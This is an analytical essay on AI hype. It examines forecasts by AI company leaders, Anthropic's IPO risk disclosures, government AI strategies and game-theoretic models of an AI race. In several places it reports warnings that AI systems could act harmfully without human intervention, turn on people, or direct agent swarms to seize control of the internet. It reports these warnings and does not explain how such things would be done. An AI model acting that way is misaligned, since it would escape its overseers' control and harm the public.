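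Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a society's shared picture of a desirable future that science and technology will make possible. Institutions stabilise this picture, and public figures perform it in speeches and ceremonies. An imaginary is broader than a fictional expectation and lasts longer. An investor can give up a fictional expectation by selling her shares, but an imaginary survives in budgets, agencies and school curricula after particular promises have failed. It also contains a view of how people ought to live, which hype need not include.

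### Why scholars reject the hype cycle

The best-known picture of hype is a chart that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. It shows expectations of a new technology climbing to a peak, falling into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recovering to a stable level. Companies use the chart to decide when to invest. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine contrast this use with their own field's interest in what expectations lead people to do.

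Many technologies don't follow the curve. Borup and Konrad describe expectations that collapse several times in the same field, and others that return with different content. Interest in graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, surged again after research on it won the 2010 Nobel Prize in physics. Borup, Brown and colleagues object in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006) that the curve is too linear. A technology keeps changing as people use it, so it may be a different technology by the time expectations recover.

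Brown and Michael identify circular reasoning in the underlying story of early optimism and later disappointment. People take high expectations as a sign that a technology is young, then cite its youth to explain the high expectations. Without a separate measure of maturity, nobody can use expectations to tell where a technology is on the curve. The chart also makes disappointment look like a normal stage on the way to success. An executive who says that AI agents are "in the trough" implies, without giving evidence, that they will recover. The innovation scholar Arie Rip called the cycle a folk theory, plainly wrong as a description but plausible enough that people base decisions on it.

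Scholars who want to make hype studies a field of its own have proposed seven tenets to replace this picture:

1. Hype comes from networks of companies, investors, journalists and analysts, and a charismatic founder can't create it alone.
2. Technologies attract it unequally. In the 1980s industrial robots dominated public debate, while programmable logic controllers, which also transformed factories, got little attention.
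3. It differs from its neighbours, including bubbles, management fashions and imaginaries. Every bubble involves hype, but hype can fade without a crash.
4. Practitioners recognise and manage it. Advisers tell start-ups to avoid phrases such as "game changer" because experienced analysts distrust them.
5. Promoters rarely bring about exactly the future they announced. They rewrite the promise as results come in and as they face new audiences.
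6. Hype continues after a product reaches the market.
7. Promoters increasingly have to answer for their claims, because analysts now rate and rank them.

### Deep hype, and promises that have come due

Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that AGI escapes the kind of accountability described in the seventh tenet. He calls AGI "deep hype", meaning long-running overpromising about the transformation of civilisation. Uncertainties that stretch into an undefined future sustain deep hype and make its promises "nearly impossible to verify in the present". Ordinary hype has to produce results before the audience loses interest, whereas deep hype can hold attention and investment for decades. He finds nine areas of uncertainty. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it will do, when it will come and what it will be worth. The other five are its effects on government, the economy, relations between states,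 human survival and ethics.

His evidence is a collection of public statements, including blog posts by Sam Altman, an essay by Dario Amodei, OpenAI's policy documents, Senate testimony, interviews and Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He gives no rule for choosing them, and used ChatGPT to help find some. The statements show that influential people make vague and sweeping promises about AGI, but not how typical those promises are. He also gets at least one sequence of events wrong, placing the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI training after a Senate hearing held that May.

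Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2024) similarly claim in *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody can validate predictions about AI's future development and effects. They then predict, also without giving a date, that AI will probably develop and spread incrementally.

Enough time has passed to check some of the promises that Belsunces Gonçalves lists. In January 2025 Altman predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would soon join the workforce. He was broadly right, since agents were doing professional work by December 2026. But he set no standard for the work, so the test is loose, and even the AI that ran the San Francisco shop at a loss meets it.

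Amodei's promise supports the charge better. In October 2024 he wrote that powerful AI, the term he prefers to AGI, could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. That year is nearly over, but its end can't prove him wrong, because he also allowed for any later date. Altman's estimate of September 2024, that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, is also hard to disprove, because two thousand days run out in early 2030 and five thousand in 2038.

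The problem in both cases is the wording, not how far ahead the forecast looks. Shane Legg said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. His forecast looked seventeen years ahead, yet it is more useful than Amodei's. No single outcome can refute a 50% estimate, but the outcome can count towards a forecaster's overall score. Demis Hassabis also gave a date when he said in 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030, and his definition of AGI is demanding. An accountant could check whether the profit threshold in the Microsoft agreement had been met, though it may be an odd way to define intelligence.

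The claim that distant promises can't be checked is too broad, because some can be checked when they fall due. Nobody can verify them today, but the same is true of a careful forecast of the population in 2060, and it doesn't show that either is exaggerated. Belsunces Gonçalves makes a stronger point about who gains in the meantime. Brown and Michael had already noticed that entrepreneurs can profit from a rising share price long before a promise falls due, while most of the harm from failure falls on investors, patients and governments.

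### When critics spread the hype

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, argues that many critics help the promoters they attack by taking a company's claims about its technology at face value and then warning of terrible consequences. He calls this "criti-hype". Someone who condemns AI companies on the grounds that AI will soon put every lawyer out of work has accepted that AI can do everything a lawyer does. The historian David Brock uses a related phrase, "wishful worries", for problems that it would be nice to have, because they would arise only if the technology worked that well.

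Pessimistic accounts of AI and disruption have done well in the media, and Audétat (2022) asks why in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, studied how ChatGPT became a sensation, using the websites of six chatbots, the public statements of seventeen prominent men in technology, and coverage in the New York Times between November 2022 and August 2024. He treats prophecies of apocalypse and of a quasi-religious calling as two sides of one story, which journalists and users helped to spread. Both kinds of prophecy presuppose that the technology is enormously powerful. Fisher and Severini found that optimists and pessimists share this premise.

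Vinsel's charge applies only to critics who haven't examined the claims themselves. Bareis's seventeen include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did some of the founding research on neural networks and now warn about where it may lead. They could be mistaken, but they aren't relying on press releases. It is also odd to call a warning hype when it turns out to be accurate, even if it helped sell the product.

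### Explaining the spread of a claim

Bareis defines hype partly as the circulation of an "exaggerated and implausible" promise. Anyone who applies this definition to AGI must first show that AGI is implausible, and a study of websites and newspaper articles can't do that. He also says that the people who drive hype don't care whether their claims are true, but the public texts he studied would read much the same if those people believed every word. Belsunces Gonçalves likewise calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", though its feasibility is the point in dispute.

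The sociology of expectations explains why a claim spreads and why people find it hard to abandon, and the explanation is the same whether the claim is true or false. In the early 1990s, computer chip development and pig-to-human organ transplantation both had enthusiastic promoters, committed money and a timetable. A sociologist who interviewed people in both fields could have seen promises turn into requirements in each, but would have had to learn about transistors and immune systems to find out which promise was inflated.

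## What company leaders say

In the autumn of 2024, the heads of two competing AI companies each published an essay about how AI would change civilisation. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted "The Intelligence Age" on his website on 23 September, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic followed with "Machines of Loving Grace" in October. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) argues that both men used the same four rhetorical moves to promote the same sociotechnical imaginary, or shared picture of a desirable future.

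### Four shared moves

Barkett chose these texts because they belong to one genre. Comparing a shareholder letter with congressional testimony would have mixed up differences between companies with differences between kinds of document. The essays also appeared within weeks of each other, and they came from rivals that profess different attitudes to risk and have reason to sound different. Barkett reasons that if their leaders still argue in the same way, the position the two companies share must be part of the cause.

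Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that connects a text's wording and omissions to its author's power. He first worked out how each essay was structured, then looked for what the essays had in common despite their very different styles. Altman wrote about a thousand words and rarely hedged, while Amodei wrote about ten thousand and hedged often.

Barkett calls the first move self-exemption, which means distancing oneself from prophecy while making prophecies. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei first explains why he usually avoids talking about AI's benefits. One reason is that he dislikes AI leaders who sound "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then suggests that powerful AI could prevent nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan within five to ten years of its arrival. Barkett thinks Amodei's criticism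 of prophets makes him more credible as a prophet himself.

Both men also present the arrival of AI as natural. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, then writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". The image of a path that already exists makes a series of investment decisions look like the next stage of history. Amodei gives a moral version, arguing that ordinary intuitions about fairness lead towards democracy and the rule of law, that this is "where humanity was already headed", and that AI offers a way to get there sooner.

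Third, company leaders concede risks inside an optimistic frame. Altman admits that the new age "will not be an entirely positive story", but in the same sentence he calls the upside tremendous. He has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and compares people who worry about their jobs with a lamplighter who can't imagine modern prosperity. Amodei gives the obstacles more space, naming five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of experiments and the laws of physics. In Barkett's view, this list mainly makes Amodei's optimistic numbers look as if he had calculated them.

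Finally, Altman and Amodei both imply that their companies are indispensable. They leave out competitors, revenue and investors, and write "we", which could mean either humanity or the company. Altman credits the whole species when he says that "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into computer chips. Amodei closes by hoping to play "some small role in making it real". A reader who wants this future can infer that somebody has to build the AI and that very few companies can.

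### Would an honest forecaster write differently?

Barkett acknowledges that the study can't show whether the essays persuaded anyone, and that imitation or shared market pressures may explain some of the similarity. The study also rests on one person's reading of two texts. It has no comparison group of similar essays by people who have no AI company, or by executives promoting some other technology, so readers can't tell whether the four moves are peculiar to AI leaders or common in any hopeful essay about the future.

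Suzanne van Geuns's comparison in The Immanent Frame supports Barkett's reading but weakens Barkett's explanation, because she heard the same message from Marc Andreessen, an investor who doesn't run an AI laboratory. Barkett limits the explanation to companies at the technical frontier that stress safety and court policymakers, and adds that only the two companies in the sample fit this description. This makes the explanation hard to test.

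A 2022 post on Altman's blog offers a rough comparison with his writing about AI. He wrote it to recruit engineers for Helion, a nuclear fusion company he had invested in. He wrote that cheap fusion would "transform the world" if Helion met its goals, named the company throughout, and gave a 2024 target of getting more energy out of the fusion reaction than went in. He promoted a world-changing technology without presenting it as the next age of history. Helion missed the target, though, so the plainer style was no more accurate.

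Some of Barkett's evidence is also weaker than it looks. Altman never disowns prophecy. The only sentence Barkett cites as a disavowal is one in which Altman concedes risk, which leaves three shared moves instead of four. Barkett quotes Amodei's 2024 essay as calling grandiose thinking "quasi-religious". That phrase isn't in the essay, although Amodei does warn there against seeing practical goals "in essentially religious terms". Barkett treats Amodei's "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War, as a forecast of permanent triumph. But Amodei wrote that AI "could optimistically lead to" such a world, and that the triumph of liberal democracy was "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

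Even with firmer evidence, the moves would not distinguish a sincere and accurate forecaster from a salesman. Someone who correctly expected AI to cure most diseases would try not to sound like a prophet. If they based the forecast on a long trend, they would describe AI's arrival as a continuation of it. If they thought the benefits outweighed the risks, they would mention the risks and remain hopeful. The fourth move makes a company head look self-interested either way, since naming the company would be advertising and leaving it out implies that it is indispensable.

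Barkett suggests testing whether a hedge is genuine by checking if it narrows the claims that follow it. Amodei does better on this test than Barkett allows. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, but he is "very skeptical" about fitting 100 years into one, because experiments take time. He puts mind uploading, which means copying a human brain into software, outside the period he is discussing. He is less confident about ending poverty than about curing disease, and sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour democracy. Altman's essay contains few claims specific enough for a hedge to narrow. Readers looking for what the two essays have in common will tend to miss this difference between the men as forecasters.

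### What they have said since

| | What is coming | When | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possibly in "a few thousand days" | Triumphant |
| Altman, June 2025 | Superintelligence | "The takeoff has started" | Reassuring |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026, or much later | Hopeful |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI, with the same definition | In as little as one to two years, or considerably later | Alarmed |

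Amodei describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026, he repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and said that such AI could be one to two years away. This made his earliest date about a year later than the one he had given fifteen months before. By December 2026, AI had met part of the definition by proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, but it still failed about half of the tasks that would take a person twelve hours.

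It is easier to hold him to the later essay. In it he sees "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few. He gives no numerical probabilities, but if nothing of the kind existed in 2031, it would be fair to say that he had been badly overconfident. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he went further in September 2026, warning that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents in seizing control of the whole internet within six to twelve months, which means by September 2027 at the latest.

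*The Adolescence of Technology* also complicates Barkett's claim that a company in Anthropic's position is under pressure to produce an optimistic vision. Amodei held the same job in January 2026 as in 2024, but he published a warning about twice as long as Barkett's estimate for the hopeful essay. It covers terrorism, dictatorship, mass unemployment and AI systems that turn on people, and it describes what is coming as "both turbulent and inevitable". Some of the earlier essay's rhetorical moves reappear. Amodei now distances himself from "doomerism", which he describes as thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way", and then tells readers that humanity "needs to wake up". He also remains hopeful, since he thinks the odds are good if people act decisively.

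Altman's definitions have changed more than Amodei's. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In a February 2025 post, "Three Observations", Altman called AGI a "weakly defined term" and used it for a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". A system could meet this description without outperforming people at most jobs. He said in a footnote that this looser public usage wasn't meant to change the separate definitions in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and that he was adding the note to pre-empt silly journalism.

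Sam Altman's dates have become harder to pin down. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) quotes his original sentence, which begins "It is possible" and has "(!)" after the number. In January 2025 he was "confident we know how to build AGI". That June, "The Gentle Singularity" (Altman, 2025) opened with "We are past the event horizon", a reference to the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. If the takeoff has already started, its start date is no longer a prediction that could prove wrong. His prediction for the 2030s is also hard to refute, since he says the decade may not be wildly different from the present in the most important ways but will probably be wildly different in others.

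One forecast in the same essay can now be checked. Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that "can figure out novel insights", and the year's mathematical proofs support his forecast. He also expected, less firmly, that robots able to do tasks in the real world would arrive in 2027.

Readers with opposite views of AI noticed how soothing the essay was. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours rapid technological progress, described Altman as "hardly a disinterested observer" and pointed out that the essay's title makes superintelligence sound manageable. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears that AI will go badly by default, thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts and then accused him of trying to convince people that everything would be fine. Altman had earlier left readers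 to infer OpenAI's importance, but by this time he was calling it "a superintelligence research company" before anything else.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has made predictions that bear more directly on how people should live. At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, he said that work would become optional within ten to twenty years and that money would eventually stop mattering. In January 2026 he told the podcaster Peter Diamandis that people needn't worry about saving for retirement, because in ten or twenty years it wouldn't matter. Musk at least gives a range of dates, but he doesn't say how likely he thinks this is, which a saver would need to know. People who save unnecessarily will have lost some spending in the meantime, whereas those who take his advice could be poor in old age if he is wrong. Even someone who thought he was 80% likely to be right would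 have good reason to keep saving.

Predicting a world without money is an odd way to sell shares, because much of the value of a young company's stock depends on profits more than ten years away, and those profits would be worth little in such a world. OpenAI once gave its own investors a milder version of this prediction. It warned that it could be hard to know what role money would play after AGI, and advised them to think of their investment as something like a donation.

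### What changes when investors can sue

A prospectus is one of the few places where a company can break the law by stating an opinion about the future that it doesn't hold. A company that sells shares to the American public has to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors can sue over false or misleading statements of important facts in the registration document, which includes the prospectus. They can't normally sue over an honest opinion that turns out to be wrong. But in the 2015 *Omnicare* case, the Supreme Court held that a company makes a false statement if it presents an opinion it doesn't hold.

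Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Ortutay reports that 93 of the 335 pages describe risks. One risk is that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Another is that models could improve too fast for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

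Anthropic tells investors roughly what Amodei tells the public, which counts against the idea that he saves his frightening warnings for journalists and politicians. But this is weak evidence that anyone at the company believes the warnings, because the law penalises companies for hiding risks and hardly ever for listing too many. Lawyers therefore list every risk they can think of. Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied the habit with a draft risk factor that offered no guarantee that the products "will not precipitate the collapse of civilization". Anthropic's lawyers also had little choice, because Amodei had written at length in his essays that the technology could endanger humanity, and a prospectus that didn't mention this would look misleading.

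The length of the risk section is also a poor measure of fear. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But the second-longest he compares, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose products pose no obvious threat to civilisation. SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk, or about 15% at most, compared with 28% for Anthropic, though SpaceX's filing also has to cover its other businesses, including rocket launches.

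The prospectus's wording is more informative than its length. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes uncontrolled AI as a danger to humanity. In the prospectus, Anthropic says that inadequate safety measures could hurt its business by leading to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public, which securities law doesn't require. An investor loses the same amount whether the company fails because of a catastrophe or a lawsuit, so the filing doesn't show which its executives worry about more.

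Optimistic statements in a prospectus should be better evidence than warnings, because they are the ones that can get a company sued. Anthropic's founders include some in a letter to shareholders, but one of them, "To build AI is to harness cognition itself", sounds like the essays and is too vague for a court to find false. The founders also describe Anthropic as a company founded in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, and Ortutay notes that Anthropic presents the sale of its shares as a step towards reducing the risks. This is Barkett's fourth move again, and here the founders make it openly. The probability they give to powerful AI by 2028 would have been more informative, because an investor could have compared it with "a very strong chance".

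### Selling with hope and with fear

Each kind of claim could have a commercial purpose. Promises of abundance attract money. When Altman published "The Intelligence Age", Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, wondered whether the timing was meant to help close a funding round of more than $6 billion. OpenAI announced the funding nine days later. Siegler also suggested other explanations, including the recent launch of a new model and Altman having some free time, and the timing fits all of them. OpenAI's later use of the phrase is better evidence. Its *Introducing the Intelligence Age* explains that the company ran its first television advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl partly to mark the start of what Altman had called the Intelligence Age. Within five months of the essay's publication, OpenAI was using its title to help sell a product, whatever Altman had intended when he wrote it.

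Warnings can also make a company look important, since a product that might endanger humanity must be extremely powerful. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slowing AI development, days after it had confidentially filed to go public. It was then valued at $965 billion. Quartz wrote that Amodei had delivered his warning in *The Adolescence of Technology* "from a podium built out of venture capital".

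Defenders answer that these men held their views before they had anything to sell. In January 2025 Altman recalled that he and his co-founders started OpenAI because they believed AGI was possible, when most of the few people who cared thought they had no chance. Altman has an interest in this account, but older documents support it. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Musk compared AI to summoning a demon in 2014. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on preventing AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, and Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found Amodei's 2026 essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work".

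This is good evidence that they didn't invent the beliefs to raise money, but the commercial explanation is still relevant. Suppose a hundred people sincerely hold different views about AI, and investors give billions to the three who expect the most from it. Those three will then run the leading companies and write the essays, so the public will hear a biased sample of opinion even though all three are sincere. A sincere believer can also choose what to emphasise, and when. Altman wrote about AI's threat to humanity's survival in 2015, but he gave the risks very little space in "The Intelligence Age", which he wrote when he had a company to finance.

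The other common defence is that warnings invite regulation, which a company would normally want to avoid. Anthropic lists regulatory intervention among the things that could harm its business, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* Amodei says that some government action will be necessary. He also asks for simple rules that impose as little burden as possible, at least until there is stronger evidence of danger. Sceptics can reply that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor, and that supporting mild rules is a sensible way to avoid harsh ones.

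The June 2026 proposal has the same ambiguity. Anthropic supported a slowdown only if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. A sincere company would probably attach these conditions, because less careful competitors would take the lead if it stopped alone. But an insincere company could also make this offer safely, because its rivals were unlikely to accept. Anthropic would give stronger evidence of sincerity by campaigning for a rule that restricted it more than its rivals, such as a limit on the kind of model in which it was ahead.

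## What governments say

Governments promise about as much from AI as company leaders do, but most are vaguer about what will arrive and when. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) promises "An industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once." AI with that much effect would be transformative under Karnofsky's definition. But the plan never uses the words AGI or superintelligence, and it gives no date for any of these changes.

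### What each government expects

The American plan describes a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. President Trump's advisers reason that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. They therefore want less regulation, faster permits for data centres, more electricity and tighter controls on chip exports. In November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. A month later he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, arguing that American companies needed freedom from regulation to win.

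The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has been more willing to name AGI. Its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) set the goal of making Europe a global leader in AI. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, quote its expectation that the next generation of models will bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". By July 2026 the Commission was using "frontier AI", a safer term because it usually means the most capable models of the day, which will always exist. Its *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) summarises advice from more than 100 experts, who thought the next one to two years could be decisive for Europe. The Commission noted that this wasn't its official position.

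Britain has used two frames. At the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is mainly about growth, and its best-known target is a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030.

China gives more dates than the other governments, but they are for the spread of AI rather than for what AI will be able to do. A 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for more than 70% of the relevant users to have AI agents and similar tools by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

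| | What is coming | Date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, July 2025 | An industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance | None | Less regulation, more data centres and power, export controls |
| European Union, April and May 2025 | A leap towards AGI; AI that approaches human reasoning | 2026, for human reasoning | Public computing centres, a more flexible budget |
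| United Kingdom, January 2025 | Rapid progress in AI, with large gains in growth | None for AI itself | Computing capacity, wider use of AI |
| China, August 2025 | An "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" | 2035 | AI throughout industry and public services |

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2022) compares the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments made much the same case for action by their leaders, which was that AI was inevitable, it would disrupt everything, and other countries were competing for it. They differed more in the society they hoped to build with AI. The sample is small, and all four countries are large powers with reasons to compete. But the governments wrote these strategies before ChatGPT, when few officials took AGI seriously, so urgent language about AI is poor evidence that a government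 expects AGI.

### Von der Leyen's forecast

The European date in the table comes from one remark in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (von der Leyen, 2025), given on 20 May 2025. Ursula von der Leyen was arguing that the EU needed a more flexible budget, because about 90% of the current one, designed in 2019 and 2020, was committed from the start. To show how much had changed since those years, she said that "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050" and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She didn't explain who "we" were or what would count as approaching human reasoning.

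The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind this claim. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) reports that the Commission took about three months to answer. It cited professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and the neural network researcher Yoshua Bengio.

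On 10 November the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen from 73 scientists, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The scientists asked her to retract her statement on AI and seek impartial evidence. More than 200 people had signed within a week. In an extract quoted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the scientists call her sources "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the spokesperson says the point was only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", and that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios.

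Neither side described the exchange quite accurately. The Commission was right that "approach" doesn't mean "reach", and some of the coverage missed this distinction. MLex's summary and L'Indipendente's Italian translation both changed her claim to say that AI would *reach* human-level reasoning. But "we expect this to happen already next year" is a forecast with a date, which doesn't fit the spokesperson's talk of scenarios.

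The extract from the letter names Amodei, Huang and Altman as her sources but leaves out Bengio. He is the hardest of the four to accuse of marketing, because he doesn't run a company selling AI and in October 2025 signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe. The letter's signatories also contrasted the executives' statements with "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove a forecast. They had a stronger complaint about the three executives, who all profit when governments expect a lot from AI. The opinions of famous people are also weak evidence for a predicted date, even when one of them is independent.

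Her argument also depended little on the date. She wanted flexibility because nobody can predict wars, floods or inventions, and in the same passage she said it was "simply impossible to determine today where innovation will lead us". A large change in the forecast in either direction would have supported this point. In July 2025 she proposed a budget of €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, up from €1.21 trillion. Liboreiro (2025), in *Von der Leyen unveils hugely increased 'strategic' €2 trillion EU budget*, quotes her describing it as "more flexible". She would have had good reasons to ask for this without any forecast about AI.

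Her claim has held up better than the letter that called it inaccurate and unscientific. By "next year" she meant 2026, and the theorems AI proved that year make it hard to deny that it approached human reasoning, at least in mathematics. This doesn't show that she had good grounds for the claim in May 2025.

### The race frame

An official who says "whoever gets there first wins" can justify spending a lot on a technology that may never arrive. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival will soon build a decisive form of AI, and that coming second would cost the country $5 trillion. The expected loss is $500 billion, so a $100 billion programme looks cheap if it would remove most of the risk. The same reasoning counts against delay, since the rival may not wait. Objecting that decisive AI is unlikely does not refute the argument, because the 10% estimate already treats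 it as unlikely. Even if sceptics persuaded the government to halve its estimate to 5%, the expected loss would still be $250 billion.

This makes a policy based on the race frame hard to change with evidence about AI. The policy depends mostly on the $5 trillion, which in turn depends on whether the winner can keep its lead. The White House chose the space race as its model. That race had a finish line, but the Soviet Union remained a superpower for two decades after losing the race to the Moon in 1969. The plan claims that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set standards, which is a much weaker claim than that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. Countries can compete for market share indefinitely, and one that falls behind can catch up.

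The security case for racing is strongest if the lead would be decisive, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects. Henry Kissinger's last book, written with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and others, warned of "a security dilemma of existential nature", in which states rush to be first because they fear what a rival would do with the technology. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a pause by America alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. A weaker version of the case doesn't depend on superintelligence. If AI is useful for cyberattacks and weapons design, which the American plan treats as a near-term risk, a government has reason to worry about being a few years behind.

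Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, thinks people in government and industry exaggerate the threat because they benefit from doing so. Defence contractors and procurement offices can sell AI weapons by warning that China might win, much as an earlier generation exaggerated the risk of catastrophic cyberwar when the everyday problem was espionage. Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, also argues that AI can't replace the human judgement about goals and values that guides military decisions. This argument is a serious reason to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. His claim that Kissinger and his co-authors contradict themselves is less convincing. They wrote that AI might bring either order or chaos, and people usually write this way to express uncertainty. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero",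 but admits that he can't do justice to the reasons in a short article.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". Officials can, for example, excuse the emissions from AI data centres on the grounds that AGI will eventually solve climate change. The institute cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed to meet its goals, and Japan didn't come to dominate AI.

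AI Now accuses both the Biden and Trump administrations of pushing American companies ahead in a "race to AGI". The accusation fits what some officials have said in interviews better than it fits the 2025 plan, whose goal is dominance in AI generally.

### When it would pay to stop

Even a government that believes a decisive lead is possible doesn't always have reason to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. They assumed racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and that a catastrophe would harm both states, whichever one caused it.

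A simplified version with two equally matched rivals shows how this can change the decision. Let a safe victory be worth 1, a safe defeat 0, and a catastrophe −C. If both pause, each still has an even chance of eventually winning safely, so the pause is worth 0.5 to each. If one of them secretly breaks the pause, and is then certain to win unless there is a catastrophe, breaking it is worth:

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C

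This is less than 0.5 when C is greater than about 2.3. So if a government thinks losing control of AI would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory would be good, it has no reason to cheat. But if its rival is already racing, stopping alone gives up the chance of victory without removing the risk, so the government may do better to race too. Roussel and colleagues call this "Trust", because both states would prefer a joint pause but each fears being the only one to stop.

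In the full model, one state can also be ahead of another. States are most likely to race when they are nearly level and don't think a catastrophe would be very damaging. They are also more likely to race when they are more certain that superintelligence is possible. A government that comes to believe company leaders' forecasts may therefore become less willing to pause, unless it also believes their warnings.

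The model can't show which situation the United States and China are in. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, which don't reveal what either government thinks. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

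### The emergency frame

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objected that it would criminalise AI that people already use. Congress has not passed the bill. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek.

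Sanders and Aschenbrenner want opposite policies, but both expect AI powerful enough to threaten a country's survival or independence. They disagree about whether the AI or the foreign rival is more dangerous, and about whether the rival could be persuaded to stop. In both the emergency frame and the race frame, a small chance of an enormous loss is enough to justify drastic action, so evidence that superintelligence is unlikely does little to weaken either case.

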